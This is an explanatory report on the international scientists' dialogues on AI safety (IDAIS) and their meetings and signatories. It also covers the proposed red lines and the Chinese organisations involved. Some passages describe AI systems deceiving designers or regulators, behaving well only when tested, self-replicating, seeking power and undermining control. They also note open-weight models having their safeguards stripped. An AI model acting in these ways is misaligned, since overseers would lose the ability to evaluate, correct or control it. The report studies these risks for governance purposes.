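The March 2024 meeting is the best documented case of the scientists taking their conclusions to the Chinese state. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) appeared a week later.

On the first day the scientists met among themselves at the Aman Summer Palace, a luxury hotel. The technical researchers described their safety work, and the group, which included governance experts such as Xue Lan, compared ways of regulating AI. By the end they had a statement proposing red lines against, among other things, AI that copies itself autonomously.

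On the second day the scientists met senior Chinese officials and the heads of companies, presented the red lines, and talked about existential risks from AI. Most of the discussion was about the need for countries to cooperate. FAR.AI reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement".

FAR.AI named one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.ai, but it named no officials or ministries. That makes the enthusiasm hard to weigh, since a vice minister who writes AI rules and a city official who welcomes foreign guests could both count as senior. Only the organizers reported this enthusiasm, and they had reason to describe the day as a success.

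Even if FAR.AI described the mood correctly, the officials risked little by showing enthusiasm. The statement did not bind any government, international cooperation on AI was already official Chinese policy, and Xi Jinping had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative five months earlier. A better test would have been to ask about something Beijing might find inconvenient, such as whether a Chinese company would have to stop training a model that crossed one of the lines. FAR.AI did not report whether anyone asked such a question.

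The meeting still had some value, because Chinese officials heard some of the best-known people in the field say that AI might escape human control, and Chinese scientists agreed. It also reached companies, which the Shaikh Group's gatherings in Geneva had not. ByteDance had stayed away from those, but its head of research signed the Beijing statement, as did the chief executive of Zhipu AI.

The second day is hard to classify. The scientists' discussion was clearly Track II. Once serving officials joined, it was either Track 1.5 or closer to a delegation lobbying a government, depending on whether the officials spoke for their ministries. FAR.AI did not say whether they did.

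Concordia AI counted 24 signatories, and some of them may not have attended the Beijing meeting in person. FAR.AI included Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who later won a Nobel Prize, among the scientists who worked on the proposals "during the event". But Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported that a trip to Shanghai sixteen months later appeared to be Hinton's first visit to China. If so, he either joined the Beijing meeting by video or only signed the text.

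### Who paid for the meetings in China

SAIF hosted the Beijing meeting "in collaboration with" BAAI, a phrase that doesn't make clear who paid for the hotel, flights or interpreters. BAAI might have contributed money, staff and invitations to officials, or only its name and contacts. BAAI is partly state-funded, so if it covered the bills, Chinese public money supported the meeting. If SAIF covered them, American donors paid for a meeting at which Western scientists briefed Chinese officials, and some hawks would object to that as well.

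The same uncertainty applies to the Shanghai meeting, whose two partners were Yao's institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading state-backed developer of AI models. Packard made its first grant for IDAIS the same year, so American money probably covered some of the cost. But SAIF and its partners have not published a budget for either event.

### The second visit to officials

The Shanghai meeting ended the day before the World AI Conference, China's flagship AI event, opened in the same city with a speech by Premier Li Qiang. The timing was practical because many of the scientists were already going to the conference. But it also placed an independent dialogue next to a government showcase, and the government could easily use pictures of the dialogue to promote the conference.

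As in Beijing, the scientists took their statement to senior officials and to executives of Chinese technology companies. IDAIS again did not name the officials. Concordia AI's newsletter reports that on the same trip Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the 24-person Politburo, one of the Party's highest bodies.

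Yao, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie joined Hinton for the conversation with Chen, which brought together people from the scientists' dialogue and the channel that Kissinger had started. Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety", according to the official readout, and the guests agreed that progress needed to be balanced with safety. Concordia AI thought Hinton had probably raised the loss of human control, since his public speeches that week were mostly about it, but neither readout lists the risks they discussed.

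The organizers' accounts describe sessions with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai but none with senior American officials. This may reflect where the meetings took place. American participants could have briefed Washington privately when they got home, as Jack Shanahan's group briefed the Pentagon. But according to the public record, the scientists have taken their message to the Chinese government far more than to the American one.

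### Research, training and visits

SAIF says it does research on AI governance, runs workshops and advises other nonprofits, in addition to organizing events. *Safe AI Forum*, a page by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, links to a paper on which areas of technical safety geopolitical rivals could work on together, and to a policy guide for IDAIS.

Its staff also supervise young researchers through MATS, an AI safety training programme. An earlier MATS description of this work, *Safe AI Forum*, listed projects on possible US–China agreements and ways to verify them. Saad Siddiqui, a former management consultant in Singapore, studied what the leading AI powers might agree on. Isabella Duan worked on loss of control and extreme misuse.

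The newer projects are more technical. MATS's *Safe AI Forum* lists three groups of them:

- **Joint testing.** Chinese and Western institutions would compare their risk thresholds and test methods, and perhaps recognize each other's results.
- **Incidents.** Researchers would design common ways to classify and report serious AI accidents, and procedures for investigating them together.
- **Verification.** They would examine whether tools such as monitoring computing power could make an international promise credible.

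Fellows should ideally speak Chinese at a native level and know people in Chinese or Western AI research.

The testing project comes closest to risking the leaks that Guest and Williams worried about. Two laboratories can compare how they decide that a model is too dangerous without revealing anything about a particular model. But the project also covers procedures for "securely sharing relevant safety evidence", and evidence that a model is safe often shows how capable it is. If a company reports that its model failed to design a working pathogen but got most of the way, its rival learns something about the model's abilities. A hawk would want to know what kind of evidence the researchers mean before deciding whether to object.

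One of the supervisors, Yawen Duan, came to SAIF from Concordia AI in Beijing, where he led work on a framework for managing severe AI risks that Concordia published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. SAIF has also kept up its links with Tsinghua. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide took a delegation to the university's College of AI for a seminar with Yao and other researchers, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

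## How scientists are recruited and what they sign

The IDAIS website does not explain how SAIF chooses participants, but it gives the names and posts of the people who signed the first four consensus statements. These lists are the best evidence of whom the organizers want to attend, and the first four rows of the table come from them. For London, Tsinghua IIIS published the list as a picture and named only the four initiators in its text, so the last row gives minimums.

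| Meeting | Signatories | Based in China | From companies | Had signed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 4 | 0 | First meeting |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 | 4 | 11 |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 11 | 2 | 16 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 3 | 21 |
| London, 2026 | At least 4 | At least 2 | Not established | At least 4 |

The company column leaves out advisers and professors who have founded a business, such as Dawn Song of Berkeley, but includes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI and Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who also hold university posts. The Venice list omits Zhang Ya-Qin, although he helped convene the meeting and appears in the photograph Gardels published with his article. If that is a mistake, Venice had 32 signatories, including 12 from China and 17 who were returning.

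The four lists contain 106 signatures from 58 people. Thirty signed only once, and six signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of SAIF. The share of returning signatories rose from just under half in Beijing to almost two thirds in Shanghai. People who know each other can finish a text in two or three days, but their agreement is weaker evidence of what AI scientists in general believe.

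Few of the signatories work in the United States. Only four of those who signed in Beijing do (Russell, Song, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Gleave), compared with thirteen signatories from China. Hinton and Bengio, the most famous Western signatories, work in Canada.

### Who gets invited

Many signatories have ties to the four initiators. Hadfield-Menell and Gleave both earned their doctorates at Berkeley with Russell among their supervisors. Xu Wei, who signed in Shanghai, is vice dean of the Tsinghua institute where Yao is dean, and He Tianxing, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, is an assistant professor there. Benjamin Prud'homme, another two-time signatory, worked with Bengio at Mila, the Montreal AI institute Bengio founded.

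Scientists are also recruited through joint writing. At least nine IDAIS signatories, including Hinton, Xue Lan and all four initiators, co-wrote a warning about extreme AI risks that *Science* published in May 2024. One of them, Gao Qiqi of Fudan University, first signed an IDAIS statement a year later, in Shanghai.

The organizers put their most senior signatories, the Turing Award winners Bengio, Hinton and Yao, in their headlines. Below them come deans, institute directors and former officials such as Fu Ying. But the lists also include Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich who signed three of the four statements, and several young researchers at SAIF. SAIF and FAR.AI staff made up five of the 31 signatories in Venice and four of the 32 in Shanghai.

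People from the host institutions also sign the statements. Three people from BAAI signed the statement from the meeting it co-hosted, and five from the two Shanghai partner institutions signed the Shanghai statement. An assistant professor's signature adds little when the dean has already signed, so each statement reflects fewer independent judgments than it has signatures.

### Who is missing

No current head of a leading American AI laboratory, and no employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft, signed any of the first four statements. Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, was the only signatory from a leading American developer, and he signed in Venice and Shanghai. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who signed in Shanghai, listed advisory roles at xAI and Scale AI.

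Chinese companies sent more senior people. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed in Beijing, and its chief scientist, Tang, signed in Venice. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up Stepfun, signed in Shanghai. But nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba signed, though their models are among the most widely used Chinese ones.

The lists are also uneven in signatories' government ties. Two of the Shanghai signatories work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry that helps write technical standards. Two Singaporeans in Venice held public posts, one as head of the country's AI safety institute. No signatory listed a post in the American government. The signatories presumably didn't officially represent their governments, which fits the kind of dialogue Guest and colleagues had described, but a hawk could point out that,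 of the two rivals, only China had signatories so close to a ministry.

The 2023 guide also advised inviting people with hawkish views of the other country. No one on the lists is known mainly for treating China as an adversary. Hendrycks, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, comes closest.

The American companies do sign other pledges. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (4 December 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to ten principles for responsible AI development after King Charles III invited industry figures to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a partner in the first IDAIS meeting, drafted the principles. Accepting general principles commits a company to little, whereas IDAIS statements call for compulsory registration, outside audits and, in the early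 texts, a third of the research budget for safety. An American company would also have to accept these terms alongside Chinese state-backed laboratories.

### Open letters

A few people write an open letter and then ask others to sign it, so signatories can accept or refuse the text but can't change it. People who sign an IDAIS statement, by contrast, have normally taken part in the discussion that produced it, though Hinton may have joined the Beijing statement remotely.

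In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton, Bengio and two scientists from Beijing, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi. Zhang and Zeng both attended the Ditchley Park meeting five months later, so the statement may have helped the organizers see which Chinese scientists were willing to discuss extinction in public. But Zhang was an initiator by then, and he may just as well have connected the organizers with the others.

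According to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to set clear limits on how people develop and use AI, and its supporters included the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. The call's *Individual Signatories* lists many employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not the heads of those companies.

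The letter's Chinese signatures came largely through people who already knew the scientists' dialogues. Tang Jie and Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing organization Concordia AI, were among the initial signatories, and BAAI chairman Huang Tiejun also signed. All three had signed an IDAIS statement. Liang Zheng, another signatory, is vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan directs. The letter and the dialogues also had funders in common, since Jaan Tallinn and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, both signed.

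In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on technological dangers, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks people at nearly every task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 1,000 people had signed when The Decoder published *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had signed the Oxford and Shanghai statements.

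Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted the signatories at eight AI companies. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. Nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba's cloud business had signed. The only one of the eight chief executives to sign was Zhang Peng of Zhipu (now Z.ai), which had been on the Beijing list.

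Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were therefore willing to sign a sentence that committed them to nothing specific, but none of them signed the call to ban what their companies are trying to build. Zhang's signature is harder to interpret. He may be more worried than they are, but a hawk would answer that a ban does the least harm to a company that is behind, and that a Chinese executive has every reason to support one that would stop OpenAI first. That doesn't explain why fifteen employees of American companies also signed.

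### What a signature commits

People sign these texts in a personal capacity. Their employers have not approved the text, and job titles are listed only to identify the signatories. A professor who signs a call for compulsory audits does not commit Tsinghua or Berkeley to supporting it. A few people avoid any confusion about whom they represent by leaving out their title, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, on three of the IDAIS lists.

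The distinction is weakest for people in charge. When Zhang Peng signs as founder and chief executive of Zhipu, readers can reasonably ask whether Zhipu will behave accordingly, because Zhang could order it to. That may be why Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is not among the signatories, although IDAIS named him among the prominent people at the Shanghai meeting. Two of his researchers did sign. His laboratory is state-backed and was a partner in the meeting, so outsiders could easily have taken his signature for the laboratory's. He may also have had a different reason.

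Chinese and American signatories run different risks. Chinese universities answer to the Party, so foreigners will tend to assume the state has approved what a Chinese professor says, even when it hasn't. The professor can also endorse ideas that go beyond official policy. The Beijing signatories proposed that an international audit decide whether each country's AI rules are good enough, and that countries that fail lose access to global markets. Thirteen people working in China signed that proposal, though it is not obvious that their government would welcome foreign auditors.

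An American who signs may displease an employer, and can't control what later happens to the other signatories. In 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to organizations it considers a threat to national security. The Western scientists who had signed alongside the two organizations' leaders in 2024 broke no rule, but their names are still on the list of signatories, where a congressional staff member looking for embarrassing associations can easily find them.

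Signatories also endorse a text in two languages, and the versions don't always match. In the English text from Oxford, which CHAI published with the Chinese one, developers must show "to regulators' satisfaction" that a system will not cross a red line. The Chinese version adds that the purpose is to obtain the regulators' approval, which is closer to a licence. The London signatories wrote in English that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" were at stake. In what Tsinghua AIR calls the official Chinese translation, the figures are hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Neither figure is likely to shape policy, but the mismatch suggests that the signatories did not compare the two versions line by line.

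### The Oxford and Beijing texts

The scientists met near Oxford on 18–20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. They wrote that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and models built from them, and to monitor large data centres and track accidents. They asked developers to undergo independent audits, share their risk assessments with the authorities and spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also asked governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion.

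They called for red lines without listing any, but they specified that if a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy.

The Beijing signatories supplied the list five months later. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines, each beginning "No AI system should" (the third has "systems") and continuing as follows:

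- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance."
- **Power seeking:** "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence."
- **Assisting weapon development:** "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or to "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention."
- **Cyberattacks:** "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm."
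- **Deception:** "be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" either "its likelihood or capability to cross any of the preceding red lines."

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a system can cross them without doing any damage. The line on power seeking forbids conduct, and the word "unduly" means someone must decide how much power is too much. The line on weapons concerns what people could do with the system's help, which a tester can check by comparing people with and without the system.

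The rest of the Beijing text describes how to keep systems from crossing the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show that their systems won't cross a line, for instance through testing or mathematical proof, so that regulators don't have to prove the opposite. The signatories repeated the request for a third of research spending but not the demand for immediate shutdown. They called the list of lines "non-exhaustive" and promised to extend it at later meetings, but the Venice signatories referred to it without adding any.

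### Does human approval still mark a boundary?

Events have tested the line on self-improvement more directly than the others. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to make the estimate.

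The Beijing signatories' ban on copying and improving covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", which fairly describes the work of an AI company. The ban therefore covers Claude's work on later models, even if that work doesn't count as Claude improving itself.

Anthropic is still within the line, since its staff approve the work and help with it, but the line would permit much more. Suppose the figure rose to 95 percent, and a few engineers read a summary each morning and clicked to accept the changes a model had made to its successor's training overnight. The approval would be explicit, and there would be some human assistance. It's hard to believe the Beijing signatories would have been comfortable with this, but their wording doesn't forbid it.

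They seem to have pictured a model that copies itself without its makers' knowledge. Instead, the makers ask the model to do the work because it is fast and useful. In that situation, approval restrains a model only if the approver understands the change and is free to refuse it. Changes are harder to understand when they come faster, and refusing them is a greater disadvantage when a competitor accepts.

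The line on self-improvement also depends on the line on deception. An engineer's approval of a change is worthless if it relies on the model's own account and the model can consistently mislead its designers. The 26 percent figure has a milder version of this problem, because models rated work that models had done. Nothing suggests that the ratings were dishonest, but they are a poor substitute for an outside measurement.

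Chinese scientists have raised the same worry. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, told the World AI Conference in July 2025 that AI was already showing a capacity for self-improvement. He had briefed the Politburo on AI three months earlier. He warned that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to Concordia AI. He also said that hurried deployment would probably weaken human oversight.

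Explicit human approval is therefore still useful for distinguishing work a company has authorized from a model acting on its own, since a copy running on servers nobody approved would be an obvious emergency. But approval no longer shows whether people control the pace. A better rule would name the decisions a person must make personally, such as starting a large training run, and require that the person have time to examine them.

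### Venice and the problem of enforcement

Six months after Beijing, the Venice signatories addressed how to enforce the red lines. They relied mainly on early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that indicate a model may be nearing a red line. If the red line is a model that substantially helps someone design a biological weapon, the threshold might be a model that can reliably do the easier half of the work. The share of research that AI leads could also be a threshold, but IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) sets no numerical thresholds for any risk.

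Under the scheme, a developer first tests a new model against the thresholds. A model below them needs only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer must write a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, like those engineers prepare in other dangerous industries. Governments could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer continues training or releases the model. Monitoring continues after release, and automatic checks would shut the model down if someone used it in conditions the safety case didn't cover.

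The signatories wanted an international body above the national authorities to make sure that each state adopts minimum requirements for registration, disclosure and "tripwires". They again suggested that countries which don't comply could lose market access. They also wanted funds for research on verification, so that one state could eventually check another's claims about its models. Possible methods include independent audits and mechanisms built into AI chips. This research would address a problem that Kissinger and Allison had left open, which is that nobody can count AI systems the way satellites counted missile launchers.

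Two copies of the IDAIS statement differ on how large the research funds should be. In the text IDAIS issued, preserved in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, the funds should reach "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. In the version Gardels printed in Noema, the target is a third. The copies also define a safety case differently. In the archived text, it must be a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, while in Noema it must show a low probability of harm in a way that others can follow. Someone evidently edited the statement after one version had gone out, and the signatures appear under both.

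Futurism, a technology news site, complained that the statement was detailed about remedies but "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they would arise. It also noted that the signatories did not say whether the new international body would belong to the United Nations. The first complaint is fair if the Venice text is read alone, because that text relies on the Beijing list for the dangers.

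The Venice signatories also asked states to treat AI safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. A hawk would doubt that safety can be separated from capabilities, because Guest and Williams had found methods that make a model both safer and more useful.

### Shanghai and deception

A tester can't trust the result if the model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. The Venice scheme depends on tests, so a deceptive model would defeat it at the first stage. In July 2025, the signatories of what Concordia AI calls the Shanghai Consensus focused on this problem. They wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and IDAIS says they supported the claim with examples and case studies.

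They asked for three kinds of action. Developers should have to pass rigorous safety evaluations, let testers attack their models, and keep monitoring after release. The international community should agree on "verifiable" red lines for behaviour, with an international body to coordinate standards. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design, so that safety doesn't depend on catching faults afterwards.

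The move from abilities to behaviour makes a breach easier to prove, because one recorded instance of deception is enough. Under a rule about abilities, an inspector has to prove a negative, that the model is unable to deceive its designers. But under a rule about behaviour, the inspector learns about the danger only after the model has shown it.

Concordia AI found much of the text familiar but thought it was more urgent, because earlier statements had put most of the risks in the future. The timeframes in the statements support this view. The Oxford signatories wrote of coming decades, and those in Beijing of "our lifetimes". Signatories in Venice wrote that catastrophic risks could arrive at any time, those in Shanghai that some systems were already undermining control, and those in London that the next serious danger was less than a year away.

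Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese team in the Brookings dialogue, is unimpressed by so much agreement. That dialogue spent five years on definitions. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) described scientists and policymakers nodding gravely at Hinton's speech in Shanghai that July, and argued that the "apparent consensus" hid a paradox, since conference after conference had identified the same shared risks.

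### London and the non-state attacker

The London signatories wrote in April 2026 that within a year, people with very little skill would acquire some of a state's cyberattack abilities, and that some damage was likely. They reasoned that the best AI systems already finish in hours programming work that takes expert teams weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. If so, some systems are very close to the fourth Beijing red line, on autonomous cyberattacks, and perhaps over it. The signatories did not discuss this, and their text does not use the phrase "red line".

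Other things disappeared as well. There is no international body, no registration scheme and no target for safety spending. Loss of control, the main concern of the first four texts, comes up at the end as a risk for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. In exchange the measures are much more concrete. On cyberattacks, the signatories asked governments to:

- harden hospitals, power grids and other critical systems
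- build their own capacity to test what AI models can do in an attack
- set up ways, with industry and with each other, to share signs of AI-enabled attacks
- pay for long-term repairs, such as rewriting old software in programming languages that rule out common errors

The signatories wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models, check the identity of people who use the most dangerous functions, and help the police and bodies such as Interpol identify attackers.

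In the biological half of the statement, the signatories expected misuse to follow more slowly, but reported that in two years AI systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on laboratory troubleshooting and similar tasks. They proposed levels of oversight modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, with the authorities testing the riskiest systems early. They also wanted all countries to require companies that synthesize DNA and RNA to screen their orders, so that someone who had designed a pathogen with AI couldn't simply order the parts.

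A footnote in Tsinghua AIR's copy of the statement limits it to attackers outside government, such as individuals and criminal groups. This makes agreement between Chinese and Western scientists possible, because no signatory has to accuse a government. It also means that they signed a text about attacks on power grids that does not cover hacking by states, the kind of hacking that most worries American officials about China.

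### Tests required by law

Under the most demanding London proposal, governments and developers would agree on a threshold of cyberattack capability, and developers would have to test any model that might reach it before releasing it. If a model crossed the threshold, its release would wait while trusted defenders used it to find and repair the flaws that an attacker would look for. The signatories wanted all this "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

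The argument for legal requirements is that voluntary caution puts a company at a disadvantage. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, praised Anthropic's documentation of its safety tests but noted that a less cautious competitor may overtake a company that delays a release to test more carefully. A legal duty removes that disadvantage if it also covers the competitor.

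It is unclear whom the compact would bind. In English, a compact can be a treaty between states, and that is the natural reading here because the adjacent sentence gives the United States and China special responsibility. The Chinese version uses *falü qiyue*, which ordinarily means a legal contract and suggests an agreement between a government and a company. Each government could make such contracts with its own developers without trusting the other. A treaty would be stronger, but each government would need a way to check whether the other's companies had tested their models, and the verification research that the Venice signatories wanted has not yet produced one.

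The London signatories thought delay mattered most for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw one after release. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of versions of such models with every safeguard deliberately removed are available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra safety testing in July 2025, but hundreds of versions without safeguards still appeared after the release.

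Delaying a model's release gives others time to prepare, but it can't protect the model's safeguards once the model is public, and the London signatories don't claim that it can. In cybersecurity, a defender who learns of a flaw in a browser can repair it before the model comes out. Biological vulnerabilities can't be repaired this way, so for open-weight models the signatories proposed removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. They admitted that this would slow the spread of the knowledge but not stop it for long.

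The Effective Altruism Forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open-weight models that can seriously help with biological attacks would cause $100 billion to $1 trillion in expected harm a year. That implies about 100,000 expected deaths a year, with each life valued at $1 million to $10 million. The post expresses doubt that the ordinary benefits of releasing such a model are as large, and treats the possible help with later and bigger AI risks as a separate question. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed likelihood of an attack, for which nobody has good evidence.

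People who value open models would prefer a less blunt rule than a ban. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, so that decisions made now don't rule out safe openness later, when models will be more capable and harder to govern. The London text is compatible with this because it leaves developers free to publish a model once the risk is under control.

Timing may be the harder problem. *Beyond the Binary* describes how DeepSeek matched OpenAI's closed model with an open one in early 2025, fell behind when OpenAI and Anthropic released new models, and nearly caught up again soon after. If open models trail closed ones by only months, a six-month delay makes little difference unless every developer near the frontier observes it. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so they would bear most of the burden. Zhipu's leaders have signed IDAIS statements,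 but DeepSeek's and Alibaba's leaders had signed none of the first four.

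## Concordia AI and the conveners based in China

Concordia AI is a small organization in Beijing run by Brian Tse, who has signed an IDAIS statement. It convenes meetings, advises Chinese developers, and publishes in English on what Chinese officials, companies and researchers are doing about dangerous AI. Many Western claims about AI safety in China are based on its work, including the count of twelve dialogues that Kimmel cited in September 2026, so outsiders have good reason to ask how independent and accurate Concordia is.

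### A social enterprise

Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI governance, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference. In Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview, Tse recalled advising OpenAI around 2019 on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. He then returned to Beijing, helped the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, and founded Concordia around that time. GovAI's *Brian Tse* credits him with the Chinese version of OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of its aims, and still calls his organization "Concordia Consulting".

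Concordia calls itself a "certified social enterprise", which is not a separate legal form in Chinese national law. Certification schemes award the label, usually to companies that pursue a social purpose, and Concordia's old name and consulting income suggest that it is a company too. A Chinese nonprofit normally needs a government department to sponsor it, but a company can charge for its services and hire staff without one. A company cannot raise money from the public as a registered charity can, and it does not have to publish accounts as an American charity does.

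The fullest statement about Concordia AI's funding is at the end of its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) described Concordia as "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political group", disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said that none of this income was related to the report.

Concordia did not name the companies that pay it fees or give any amounts. Its statement also leaves out foundations and private donors, who may or may not contribute. Concordia can evidently pay well, since a 2025 advertisement for a job in its Beijing office, *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, offered between $76,000 and $108,000. Outsiders can trace some of the Safe AI Forum's funding to named donors, but none of Concordia's. The fees matter most, because Concordia also judges how safe Chinese companies' models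 are, and readers can't tell whether it judges its own clients.

Concordia is independent of the government but works with it. Tse told Cognitive Revolution that Concordia sits on national committees that write AI standards and gives expert advice to government bodies. It also holds the post of deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. A Beijing group would find it hard to influence Chinese rules without such ties. Still, Concordia has reasons to stay on good terms with the officials whose policies it describes to foreigners.

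### Counting papers and reading documents

Concordia published its first *State of AI Safety in China* report in October 2023. Tse handed it to other guests at Britain's AI Safety Summit, and Concordia's staff briefed more than a dozen organizations on it, including Brookings and Google DeepMind. New editions followed in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

The reports are best known for counting Chinese research papers on the safety of the most advanced AI. Zhou and colleagues included only papers on large models or AI models for science, and only if Chinese authors had contributed substantially. They listed a group as leading if its members were among the last two or three names, where senior researchers usually appear, on at least three papers. They found about six papers a month in mid-2023 and nearly fifteen a month by spring 2024. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent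 Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the count in the 2026 edition was about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

That is rapid growth, but Chinese AI research as a whole has also grown, so the counts don't show that safety takes up a larger share of it. They also don't show that companies use the results. Zhou and colleagues found that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu and DeepSeek had disclosed some efforts to make models follow instructions and avoid toxic content, but no testing for more extreme dangers. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, said that almost 20 percent of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics, a claim the researchers called difficult to verify.

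Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covers policy as it appears and had a little over 700 subscribers in May 2024. Its index page lists a thirty-first numbered brief at the end of October 2026, along with special editions on the World AI Conference and the Trump–Xi talks. Recent briefs cover a regulator's warnings about loss of control, a new version of the national AI safety framework and China's new export controls on AI.

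The newsletter often points out when Chinese announcements are less significant than they sound. When China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, *AI Safety in China #23* said the clause created no new legal requirements. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had accepted that highly capable AI might escape human control, but ranked the danger a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. English readers can check that summary against *ChinAI #343*, in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translated the main points of what appears to be the same report, by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

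### One claim against the Chinese rule

Tse was less cautious when he wrote for a general American audience. In 2025 he published an op-ed in Time, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, to rebut the argument that America can't risk having safety rules because China has none. His evidence included the claim that "Regulators require pre-deployment safety assessments for generative AI."

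The rule behind the claim is Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires assessments, but only of services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. Article 2 exempts organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

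Under these measures, whether a company needs an assessment depends on who will use its model, whereas the London signatories wanted a test whenever a model might reach a dangerous level of capability. For example, a Chinese company whose model could find security flaws in any operating system would need an assessment of the service before putting the model into a public chatbot. If it used the model only internally, or sold it only to customers abroad, the measures would require no assessment, however dangerous the model was.

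The assessment also differs in content. The technical standard that developers have followed since February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Other items cover discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. The standard also contains an instruction to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, but no test for either. HRIC (2026), the monthly digital rights report of Human Rights in China, describes further research that found such standards increasingly include political requirements.

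Part of the difficulty is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (preventing harm from AI) and security (protecting systems, or the state, from attack). Zhou and colleagues explained this in 2024 and translated ambiguous cases as "safety/security". In *Time*, Tse wrote only "safety", so American readers would naturally think of tests for catastrophic misuse.

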